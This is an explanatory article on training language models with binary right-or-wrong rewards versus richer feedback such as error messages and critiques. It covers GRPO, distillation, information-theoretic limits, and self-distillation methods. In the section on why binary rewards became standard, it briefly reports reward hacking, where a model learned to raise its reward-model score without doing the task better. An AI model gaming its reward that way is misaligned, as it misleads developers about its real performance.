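# Rich feedback versus right-or-wrong signals in training AI systems

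## What is the difference between a right-or-wrong signal and rich feedback?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, first learn to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Developers then train them further on particular tasks. The model produces an answer, a person or a program evaluates it, and training adjusts the model based on the evaluation. If the evaluation is only a verdict, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the signal is a binary reward. Rich feedback is any signal that contains more than the verdict, such as an error message, a written criticism or a correction. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) describes training on a single right-or-wrong bit per answer as the dominant way to train models for reasoning, and adds that many settings could supply much more information.

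A two-line program is enough to show the difference. A user asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, leaving out n itself, and the model generates this:

```python
def numbers_up_to_n(n):
    return list(range(1, n + 1))
```

Python's `range` stops one short of its upper limit, so the `+ 1` includes n. For n = 5, the function returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, but the user wanted 1, 2, 3, 4. This example adapts one from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), in which the user asks for all the numbers and only later says to exclude n.

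### One mistake in five forms

The same failure can enter training in several forms. The function does not crash by itself, so the runtime error below comes from a hypothetical longer program that calls it and divides by n − k for every number k in the list. When k equals n, Python stops with a division-by-zero error.

| Signal | Content | Locates the fault? | Contains a remedy? | Available in use? |
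|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 0 | No | No | Only with an automatic check |
| Failed test | Input 5, output [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], expected [1, 2, 3, 4] | No, it shows a symptom | Only the right output for one input | If the user has tests |
| Runtime error | ZeroDivisionError, line 8 | It gives a line, perhaps the wrong one | No | If the model can run code |
| Critique | "`range` already leaves out its upper limit. Use n, not n + 1." | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
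| Corrected program | `return list(range(1, n))` | By comparison with the attempt | Yes, in full | No |

The signals differ first in quantity. The binary reward is one bit however long the program is, while a critique grows with the number of things to criticise. A longer signal does not always identify the mistake, though. The runtime error is longer than the 0 and quite precise, but it gives line 8, where the division failed, and the mistake is in line 2. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a typical weakness of feedback from tools, where the output is accurate but the model attributes it to the wrong cause.

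The work needed to produce a signal depends largely on whether it contains a remedy. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places written feedback between the bare reward and the full demonstration. A sentence can point to an error, name a constraint that the answer violates or suggest a fix, and it takes less work than a complete solution. Machines produce some of these intermediate forms automatically. The coding environment that Hübotter and colleagues built, modelled on the practice site LeetCode, reports failed tests with the input, the output and the expected output, and crashes with a line number and the last input.

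Feedback also differs in when it is available. A coding assistant can often run its program and read the error before the user sees anything. Song and colleagues point out that most criticism from people is available only during training, and users want a good answer the first time. Tayal and colleagues make the same distinction based on how long the effect of feedback lasts. A critique pasted into the conversation may improve one answer, but it doesn't change the model. If the critique is used in training, it can affect every later answer, but only if some procedure turns it into a change in the model.

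### What training changes

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model generates an end marker or reaches its length limit. One complete answer is called an attempt, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers (usually billions of them) that training changes.

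Nearly everything in the faulty program is fine. The mistake is in one choice after `range(1, n`, where the model gave, say, probability 0.9 to `+ 1` and 0.1 to the closing bracket. Good training would swap those two probabilities and change little else.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model by example. Developers supply a correct text, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens given the tokens before it. Training minimises the sum of −log p over all tokens, where p is the model's probability for the token in the text. A token with probability 0.1 contributes 2.3 and one with probability 0.9 contributes 0.1, so surprising tokens have the largest effect on the weights. Somebody has to write the texts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, cites this labour as a drawback and adds that human solutions often leave out the steps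 in which the solver reflects and checks. The model also learns from text it would not have generated, so after an early slip of its own it is in a situation the examples never covered, and its errors can compound.

Distillation replaces the written example with a second model, the teacher. A student model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, such as 0.95 for the bracket and 0.03 for `+ 1`. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over tokens of p(teacher) × log(p(teacher) / p(student)), which is zero when the two models' probabilities agree. As *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) observes, fine-tuning on a teacher's texts approximates this with less computation, using one token drawn from the teacher in place of its whole list of probabilities.

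In on-policy distillation, the student generates the attempt and the teacher only grades it, token by token. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) calls the technique a standard component of later-stage training. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that opened the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what came before.

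Distillation needs a better model to serve as the teacher, and a developer whose own model is already the best has none. One attempt to get around this is self-distillation, in which the same model acts as the teacher, with the feedback in its prompt.

### Reinforcement learning with a binary reward

Reinforcement learning can train a model without a text to copy or a teacher. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker marks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. The common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

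Take eight attempts at the function, two right and six wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and their average is 0.25. The advantage of an attempt, the number that determines how far training raises or lowers its probability, is its reward minus the average:

- right attempts: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- wrong attempts: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Every token of an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. The average estimates how hard the problem currently is for the model, so a success on a problem it usually fails gets a larger advantage than a success on one it usually solves. If all eight attempts fail, the average and every advantage are 0, and the weights don't change. Older methods trained a separate value model to make this estimate. That model was typically about as large as the one being trained, and it was hard to make accurate at each token when the only reward came at the end.

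*DeepSeekMath* also describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula, which shows how closely related they are. For each token, training computes the change in the weights that would make the token more probable and multiplies it by a coefficient. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from a dataset and the coefficient is always 1, while in GRPO the model generates the text and the coefficient depends on the advantage, so it can be negative. GRPO also has a clipping rule that limits how far one update can move the model from the version that generated the text.

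The original formula also divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.43 here, so that +0.75 and −0.25 became +1.73 and −0.58. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that this gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. A group split seven to one has a standard deviation of 0.33, so the division roughly triples its advantages, while it only doubles those of an evenly split group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, raises the same objection, arguing that even splits provide the real information. Liu and colleagues drop this division. They also drop a second division, by the length of the attempt, because it spreads the penalty for a wrong answer thinly over a long text and so favours long wrong answers over short ones.

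Training on a signal this small can improve a model a lot. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero using GRPO, without prior supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded only a correct final answer and the required layout. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, and training ran for 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

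### Which token was to blame?

In the six wrong attempts, `def`, `return` and the `+ 1` that caused the failure all receive −0.25. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an attempt caused its success or failure. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers connected with this problem, defines a token's credit as the difference in expected reward between that token and an alternative, when both start from the same point and continue by the same rules. After `range(1, n`, choosing `+ 1` leads to a reward of 0 and closing the bracket leads to 1, so the credit of `+ 1` relative to closing the bracket is −1.

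GRPO never computes this, but it still arrives at the right answer on a short program. Suppose all eight attempts are identical up to `range(1, n`, then two close the bracket and succeed, while six add `+ 1` and fail. Ignoring the division by length, each success pushes every shared token up by 0.75 and each failure pushes it down by 0.25, so the pushes on shared tokens cancel out. That leaves a push of +1.5 on the closing bracket and −1.5 on `+ 1`. Comparing the attempts locates the fault, though no single reward contained its location.

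This cancellation works so well because the attempts overlap. Long attempts at a hard problem diverge within a few words, so the cancellation holds only on average, over far more than eight attempts. Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that still works for shorter texts. Attempts have since become much longer. A solution to a school arithmetic problem takes about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on AIME problems. Agents, which are models that act over many rounds with tools such as a browser or a code editor, produce even longer attempts. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, they averaged about 64 rounds and 131,000 tokens per task. If a single wrong command in round 3 makes the attempt fail, it gets the same penalty as the dozens of sensible actions that followed. Thinking Machines compares this to learning chess only from the results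 of one's games, with no coach to point out the losing move.

### Why the binary reward became standard

Binary rewards are popular largely because they cost little, since no person has to read the model's answers. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that must put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, where a simple rule can compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler runs the model's program against prepared tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave this approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

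The main alternative at the time was a reward model, a second network trained to score answers, rather than written feedback. GRPO itself was first used with one. DeepSeek gave up reward models for reasoning tasks because it found that, in large-scale training, they were open to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to raise its score without doing the task better. A fixed rule is harder to exploit in this way. Reward models also had to be retrained, which took substantial computing resources.

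The binary reward is also directly tied to what developers want, because its average over many attempts is the share of problems the model solves. Hübotter and colleagues, who argue for rich feedback, acknowledge that the advantages they derive from feedback are biased with respect to expected reward, unlike GRPO's. Judging only the final answer also leaves the model free to find its own method. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold a model back, so they didn't constrain how it reached its answers, and it learned to check its own work without examples to imitate.

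A right-or-wrong signal is only as reliable as the checker that produces it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that real checkers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. In programming, a reward of 0 also discards useful information, because the test run that produced it usually reported the failing input or the line number too. Many tasks have no such checker. DeepSeek could not build a reliable reward for work such as writing, so its developers went back to examples prepared by people and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

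## How much can a learner get from one bit?

A binary reward takes up one bit of storage, but it usually contains less than one bit of information. Information theory measures the information in an outcome by how uncertain it was beforehand. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the verdict on one attempt contains, on average, this much information, known as its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

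A right-or-wrong signal provides the most information, an average of 1 bit per attempt, when the model's probability of success, p, is 0.5. At p = 0.01 the average is about 0.08 bits, because nearly every attempt fails and each failure provides only 0.0145 bits. A success provides 6.6 bits but happens about once in a hundred attempts. The formula is symmetrical, so a problem that the model solves 99% of the time is just as uninformative.

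Seeing the right answer gives a model −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to that answer, so a worse model gets more bits. *bits per sample*, an essay on the website of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compares seeing the right answer with getting a right-or-wrong verdict for a model that has to continue "The sky is" with one token. By these formulas, an untrained model that chooses evenly among 100,000 tokens gets 16.6 bits from seeing "blue" and about 0.0002 bits from a verdict on its own guess. The essay adds that success rates should be put on a logarithmic scale, since going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes roughly as much computing as going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. On that scale, the verdict is competitive only for a short stretch at the end of training.

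### Guessing a four-digit code

For example, if a combination lock has 10,000 equally likely codes, identifying the right one takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits of information, whatever kind of feedback the learner gets.

| What the lock shows after a guess | Information in the first response | Guesses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.0015 bits | About 5,000 on average |
| Which digits are wrong | 1.9 bits | At most 10 |
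| The correct digits | 13.3 bits | 2 |

If the lock signals only "right" or "wrong", the learner has to try combinations one at a time. If it marks which digits are wrong, the learner can try a new digit in every unsolved position at once, and so needs at most ten guesses. If it shows the correct digits, the learner can copy them on the second guess.

The first lock could be opened much faster with only two possible responses if they indicated whether the code was below a chosen number, such as 5000. The learner could then halve the range each time, and 14 responses would identify any code. A binary reward indicates only whether the whole attempt is right, and for a hard problem it almost never is.

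### When every attempt fails

GRPO often can't use even this small amount of information. If a problem has a 1% success rate, a group of eight attempts has about a 92% chance (0.99⁸) of all failing, which gives GRPO no update. For a success rate p, a group of N attempts gives no update with probability pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Knapsack RL* that it takes 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1 attempts on average to see at least one success and one failure. That is 3 attempts at p = 0.5 and 100 at p = 0.01. At p = 0.01, a group needs 229 attempts to have a 90% chance of including both.

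They also measured the waste in a real training run. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, made eight attempts at each of 256 problems per step, and the share of attempts that contributed to an update stayed below 60%. Early on, up to 95% of problems produced only failures. After about 1,000 steps, the useful share had fallen to about 20%, when the model was solving many problems on every attempt and still failing others on every attempt.

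They keep the binary reward but move attempts from easy problems to hard ones, with as many as 93 on a single problem. Average scores rose by 2 to 4 points. They estimate that matching this gain with the same number of attempts on every problem would take about twice as much computing. So some of the waste comes from how developers distribute attempts.

A group with one success in it gives an update, but a very noisy one. Song and colleagues calculate the noise for a single direction, out of the huge number in which training can change the weights. Each attempt gives an estimate of whether moving in that direction would make success more likely. The estimate is the attempt's reward multiplied by how strongly the move would raise that attempt's probability, so it is 0 for a failed attempt, which has reward 0. The average estimate is therefore proportional to p, the probability of success,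 while its typical size (the root mean square) is proportional to √p. The ratio of signal to noise is at most √p.

Averaging over N attempts improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √N, so the signal stands out from the noise only when N reaches roughly 1/p, where p is the success rate. Finding out whether to move the weights forwards or backwards along one direction therefore takes roughly 100 attempts at a 1% success rate, and roughly 10,000 at 0.01%.

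The proof assumes that all attempts come from the starting model, so the result describes early training, and the model needs fewer attempts as its success rate rises. The proof also assumes plain REINFORCE, a forerunner of GRPO that uses the raw reward without subtracting a group average, and an idealised model whose answer probabilities depend on a weighted sum of features.

Song and colleagues also point out that successful attempts may resemble one another in ways that leave almost no signal along some directions, a problem that more attempts would not solve. Training the model to predict the critique could supply the missing signal, but only if the critiques vary enough along those directions. Song and colleagues assume this variation in their proof, and they don't prove that the training raises the reward.

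### Right or wrong versus the right answer

Learning theorists have studied the same comparison most precisely in classification, where a learner assigns one of k labels to each item. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024) gives the example of sorting images into more than 10,000 categories. A person could supply the correct category or only say whether the learner's guess was right. Theorists call the second kind of feedback bandit feedback, after the gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine he chose.

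Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, showed that bandit feedback increases the learner's mistakes by at most a factor of 8k log k. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, lowered this bound to a constant times k and showed that the increase is that large for some problems. The intuition is the same as for a single digit of the lock, where finding the answer by elimination can take k − 1 wrong guesses, but only one if the learner sees the label after guessing. Both results assume that some rule among the learner's candidates labels every item correctly.

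Without that assumption the penalty can disappear, as Erez, Cohen and colleagues showed in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* (2024). Their learner sees randomly drawn items and must find a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best available. Even with correct labels this takes on the order of 1/ε² items, because detecting small differences between error rates requires large samples. With right-or-wrong feedback, their algorithm needs on the order of k⁹ + 1/ε² items, where k is the number of labels. Both figures also contain a factor for the number of candidate rules. The algorithm first guesses at random, then uses the items it got right to choose better guesses. As ε shrinks, the 1/ε² term dominates and the number of labels has almost no effect on the total.

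That result is striking, but it matters only when ε is very small. With ten labels, k⁹ is a billion, so ignoring constants, the second term is larger only when ε is below about 0.00003. Language models also have far more than ten labels to choose from. If each complete answer counts as a label, k grows exponentially with the length of the answer, and a penalty proportional to k would make learning hopeless for a model that gave every answer the same probability.

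### A theory of language feedback

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, extend this kind of analysis to feedback in words. Their learner takes an action and reads a response, but never sees the reward. It considers a set of hypotheses, each of which describes the problem fully enough to determine how good every action is. The theory needs three assumptions:

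- Given a hypothesis, the learner can work out the reward for any action.
- The learner can check how well a piece of feedback fits a hypothesis.
- The feedback is unbiased, so on average no hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by what they call the transfer eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest series of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after feedback on the earlier ones. They calculate it for a problem whose hidden solution has L steps, with S options at each step. The combination lock is the case where S = 10 and L = 4.

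| Feedback | Order of difficulty | With S = 10 and L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | Sᴸ | 10,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 40 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 4 |
| The whole solution | 1 | 1 |

The second row has 40 tries where the lock took 10, because the lock marked all four digits at once. The difference between the first two rows matters most. Locating the first error replaces one search through every combination with L short searches, and the saving grows exponentially with the number of steps. A correction also removes the search within each step.

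Xu and colleagues also prove that if the feedback always lets the learner tell apart hypotheses that imply different rewards, learning from it is no harder, by this measure, than learning from the reward. Their algorithm, HELiX, discards hypotheses the feedback contradicts and tries the action that looks best under the most optimistic hypothesis left. Its total shortfall over T rounds, compared with always taking the best action, grows no faster than about T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the hypothesis set. The average shortfall per round therefore tends towards zero. If the feedback is random text, the dimension is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

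It is unclear how much of this applies to training a language model. The theory assumes that the learner never misreads the feedback and that the feedback doesn't systematically favour a false hypothesis, which excludes the most obvious ways a critique can fail. It also concerns a model that learns by reading feedback in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) applies the measure to training and concludes that reward-only learning gets exponentially harder as the answer gets longer. But that calculation assumes a single correct sequence among all possible ones, whereas a programming problem has many correct answers and a trained model already favours plausible ones.

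The dimension can also make an easy problem look hard. If the feedback identifies the best action but gives no information about the rewards of the others, the dimension is infinite, even though the learner can solve the problem in one step. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave finding a better measure as an open question.

### What a count of bits leaves out

Comparisons of message length make rich feedback look better than it is. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a text of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can contain up to 17,600 bits, against 3.3 bits for a score from 1 to 10. The paper states that this is an upper limit, and a text of random tokens would reach it. In the four-digit lock example, no message can contain more than 13.3 bits about the code, however long it is. A critic could also point out the `range` mistake in dozens of ways, and the choice of wording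 adds bits to the message but no information about the program.

Information about the task may still be useless to a particular learner. An extreme case is a perfect critique in a language the model can't read. *Verification with Transfer* (2026), a theoretical paper on how solving some tasks helps with others, also distinguishes delivered information from usable information.

Very little information can make a large difference. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a developer who completes eight training runs and uses feedback on correctness for nothing except picking one of them. The choice conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If there are only two candidates, a single bit can be enough to pick a perfect model over a poor one.

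Differences in computing further complicate the comparison. *bits per sample* calculates information per unit of computing by multiplying attempts per unit of computing by bits per attempt. Rich feedback raises the bits per attempt, but it can lower the number of attempts per unit of computing. That drop is small when the feedback is an error message that the test run produces anyway. Hübotter and colleagues add only one step to GRPO, in which the model recomputes the probabilities of an existing attempt with the feedback in its prompt. This is much faster than writing a new attempt because the computer can process all the tokens in parallel.

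Critiques written by another model require extra computing. Song and colleagues used a critic with 235 billion weights to comment on the answers of a learner with 8 billion, and the learner then wrote a second attempt. A fair test would let the binary-reward learner make extra attempts with the same amount of computing that the critic used. Speed-ups that count only the learner's attempts leave out the critic's computing, so they can overstate the advantage of critiques.

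### Why a few bits can be enough

If each attempt provides at most one bit, an entire training run provides little information. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) makes this estimate for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. The model generated the attempt, so the update direction that would make that attempt more likely contains no new information about which answers earn a reward. That information comes only from the advantage, which contains at most log₂ B bits if it can take B different values, regardless of the attempt's length or the model's size.

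At one bit per attempt, 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems provide 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts provide 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte, and its accuracy on the AIME rose by more than 60 points. The true amounts must be lower, because an attempt provides a full bit only when the model has a 50% chance of success, and few problems meet that condition. Thinking Machines presents one bit per attempt as an upper bound and notes that it may apply only to policy gradients. A model also trained to predict what it observes could learn more from each attempt.

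Thinking Machines tested a prediction that follows from this estimate. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. If reinforcement learning provides so little information, even a very small set should be able to store it. On mathematics problems, the smallest standard version of LoRA, which trained about 3 million weights on an 8-billion-weight model, performed as well as training the whole model.

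In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all, on top of the frozen model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With GRPO and a binary reward, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters on worked solutions reached only 83%. With 120 parameters, the gap widened to 95% against 84%. Fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same accuracy as GRPO.

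Their explanation is that a worked solution contains many bits but doesn't separate the reasoning that matters from incidental wording, so the model has to absorb both. Under reinforcement learning, features that lead to success consistently occur with the reward, while the effects of other features cancel out over many attempts. This counts against the assumption that more information is always better. A critique that names the mistake might avoid the problem, but Morris and colleagues didn't test critiques.

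The 15-point gain probably overstates what the model learned about arithmetic. In another setup in the same paper, the untrained model already scored 88% on GSM8K, so some of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems before. Still, training just 13 numbers raised the average over six harder mathematics tests from 40% to 50%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55%.

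A change this small can work only because the model could nearly do the task already. In the lock example, earlier training has narrowed 10,000 codes down to a handful, and once two equally likely codes are left, "right" or "wrong" provides a full bit. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, similarly argues that a strong model can improve within tens or hundreds of steps because the few bits in a reward are all about the task, while most of the bits in ordinary text are irrelevant to it. The same few bits could never teach a model language from scratch. On a problem that the model never solves, the reward is always 0, so it has zero entropy and provides no information, but an error message or a critique can still contain something new.

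## How can a written explanation change a model's weights?

A critique pasted into a conversation can help a model fix one answer, but it doesn't change the weights. To be useful, training has to use the critique to change the weights so that the model answers better on its first attempt, when it has no critique to read.

One option is to run reinforcement learning on the whole conversation. In Song and colleagues' set-up, a model makes a first attempt y₀ at a question x, and a critic writes a critique c. The model then makes a second attempt y₁ from a prompt x₁ that contains the question, the first attempt and the critique. Training maximises the sum of the two attempts' rewards, R(y₀) + R(y₁).

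A model can raise this sum just by getting better at following critiques. Rewarding the second attempt changes the probabilities of tokens after the long prompt x₁, but it may not change them the same way after x alone. Song and colleagues found that this training mostly improved second attempts. On one set of logic puzzles, first attempts were right 35% of the time, compared with 37% for a model trained without second attempts. On another type of puzzle, however, first attempts improved a great deal.

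More directly, developers can train the model to produce the revised answer without seeing the critique, train it to predict the critique, use the critique to re-score the original attempt, or convert the critique into rewards for particular phrases.

### Training on the revised answer

An early method uses the critique to produce a better answer and then trains the model on that answer. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) was its first version. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, applied it to summaries of 5,000 posts from the discussion site Reddit:

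1. A model summarises a post.
2. A person describes the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. The model generates five revisions from a prompt that contains the post, the summary and the feedback.
4. For each revision, the model answers a yes-or-no question about whether the new text incorporates the feedback. The revision with the highest probability of "Yes" wins.
5. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the winning revision given the post alone.

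The last step trains the model to write the winning revision from the post alone, without the first summary or the feedback. Its loss is −log π(y₁ | x), where π is the model's probability, x is the post and y₁ is the winning revision.

The theory behind the method starts from an ideal model that generates each summary with a probability proportional to exp(β × quality), where a larger β favours the best summaries more strongly. Nobody can sample from that model, so Scheurer and colleagues use the revisions instead. In theory, each revision should be weighted to correct for the difference between the ideal model and the process that produced the revisions. They can't calculate these weights, so they assume that the feedback made all revisions about equally good, and then keep only the best one.

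The method needs a model that can follow feedback, and at the time few could. In one test, models had to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and a version with 6.7 billion weights did so 8.2% of the time. Choosing among the revisions was also hard, and human judges preferred the selected revision to a randomly chosen one only 56% of the time. Smaller models have since become much better at revising, and Song and colleagues' learner has only 8 billion weights.

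Fine-tuning on good revisions makes no use of the bad ones. Song and colleagues' method RLTF-SD, short for reinforcement learning from text feedback with self-distillation, learns from both. For each second attempt y₁, it changes the weights by

A(y₁) × ∇ log π(y₁ | x), where A(y₁) = R(y₁) − average of R(y₀)

The term ∇ log π(y₁ | x) is the change in the weights that would make the revised answer more probable given only the question. The advantage A(y₁) determines the size and sign of that change. It is calculated by subtracting the average reward of the first attempts in the group, which is unusual because GRPO would subtract the average reward of the second attempts.

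Suppose two of eight first attempts are right and, after the critiques, all eight second attempts are right. GRPO would subtract the second attempts' average score, 1, from each of their scores, so every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from eight correct solutions to a problem it usually fails. Subtracting the first attempts' average, 0.25, instead gives each correct revision an advantage of +0.75 and would give a wrong one −0.25.

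The usual baseline therefore works less well as the critiques improve. If second attempts succeed 95% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no failure (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66) and produce no update. When first attempts are the baseline, successful revisions still produce an update unless the model already solves the problem every time without a critique. RLTF-SD still needs some successes, because its advantages are all 0 if every first attempt and every revision fails.

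### Why RLTF-SD accepts some bias

A training signal is unbiased if its average over many attempts points in the direction that raises expected reward. Its variance is how widely individual estimates scatter around that average. Averaging over more attempts reduces the effect of variance but doesn't reduce bias.

RLTF-SD as written above is biased because the model generated y₁ with the critique in its prompt, but the update changes how the model answers without it. Multiplying each update by π(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x₁), the probability of the revised answer without the critique divided by its probability with it, would correct this bias exactly. Answers that the model would almost never produce without the critique would then have little effect on training.

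The correction multiplies one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less probable without the critique, the answer gets a weight of 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A few answers with unusually large weights then dominate the average, and the variance becomes very high.

Song and colleagues tried the correction with two kinds of limit on its weights, but training was less stable than with no correction. They concluded that a mild bias does less harm than the variance the weights add, and dropped the correction. The formula still includes the reward, which limits the damage from a bad critique. A wrong revision gets a negative advantage whenever at least one first attempt succeeded.

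### Predicting the critique

Song and colleagues' other method, RLTF-FM (for feedback modelling), trains the model to write the critique itself. The prompt contains the question and the attempt, and the target is the text that the real critic wrote. The loss is the one that supervised fine-tuning uses, with the critique as the example to copy:

loss = −log π(c | x, y)

Training treats the attempt y as fixed text, so the loss changes how the model describes mistakes and doesn't directly make any answer more or less likely. Song and colleagues combine this loss with ordinary reinforcement learning and maximise R(y₀) + R(y₁) − λ × loss, where λ sets the weight of the critique loss.

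Learning to predict critiques probably improves a model's answers because the same weights produce both. To give a high probability to the sentence "`range` already leaves out its upper limit", the model needs internal features that distinguish `range(1, n)` from `range(1, n + 1)`. Those features can also affect which of the two it generates. This would supply the signal that rewards alone leave out in Song and colleagues' analysis of noise.

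Every failed attempt can have a critique, so this loss changes the weights even when all the rewards are 0. But it has no term that connects describing a mistake with avoiding it, so a model could in principle learn to critique its errors accurately without making fewer of them. Only the reward in the combined objective discourages this.

A model that has learned to imitate the critic can also critique and revise its own answers after training. Song and colleagues let the model do this for up to five rounds, and most of the improvement came in the first few.

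### Re-scoring the original attempt

RLTF-SD learns from a new answer that the model generates after the critique. *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization*, or SDPO, the method of Hübotter and colleagues, goes back to the original attempt and uses the feedback to work out which tokens to change:

1. The model makes several attempts at a question x.
2. A program or a judge returns feedback f on each attempt, such as an error message.
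3. The training software builds a second prompt from the question, the feedback, an instruction to solve the question correctly and, if another attempt in the group succeeded, that solution.
4. The software places the original attempt after this prompt, as if the model had generated it there, and computes the model's probabilities for every token.
5. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback.

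The model in step 4 is the self-teacher, and the model without the feedback is the student. They can share the same weights and differ only in their prompts. The self-teacher doesn't generate anything.

SDPO measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for distributions p and q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. It is large when p gives a high probability to tokens that q makes unlikely. The order matters, because KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) are usually different numbers.

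SDPO puts the student first. If hₜ is the part of the attempt before position t, the loss is

loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, hₜ) ‖ π(· | x, f, hₜ) )

Training treats the self-teacher's probabilities as constants. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback, which would make the self-teacher's probabilities match the student's without improving the student.

The loss is equivalent to giving every possible token at every position its own advantage:

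Aₜ(v) = log( π(v | x, f, hₜ) / π(v | x, hₜ) )

A token's advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if the feedback makes it less likely. In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, the model Qwen3-8B generates `range(1, n + 1)`, and the user replies "Don't include n." With that reply in the prompt, the self-teacher lowers the probability of the tokens that include n and leaves most others almost unchanged. The reply contains no code, so the model has to infer which part of the program the reply refers to.

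With invented but plausible numbers, the student gives `+ 1` a probability of 0.9 and the closing bracket 0.1. The self-teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The advantages are then:

- `+ 1`: log(0.05 / 0.9) = −2.89
- closing bracket: log(0.95 / 0.1) = +2.25
- `def`, with the same probability in both cases: log 1 = 0

SDPO gives the closing bracket an advantage even though the model never generated it in this attempt, so it can raise the bracket's probability from a single failed attempt. GRPO could raise that probability directly only if another attempt in the group had used the bracket. To save memory, Hübotter and colleagues calculate separate advantages for about 100 of the student's most probable tokens at each position and treat the rest as one group.

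Because the self-teacher uses the student's weights, it improves as the student learns, but the two can also get worse together. When Hübotter and colleagues let the self-teacher change as fast as the student, training eventually broke down. In one stable version, the self-teacher has its own copy of the weights, which moves 1% of the way towards the student's weights at each step. The researchers also replaced the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

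### Showing the self-teacher a reference solution

Many mathematics datasets include worked solutions but no comments on a model's mistakes. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses these solutions in a similar method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). The self-teacher sees the reference solution during training, and this solution is privileged information because the student won't have it in use.

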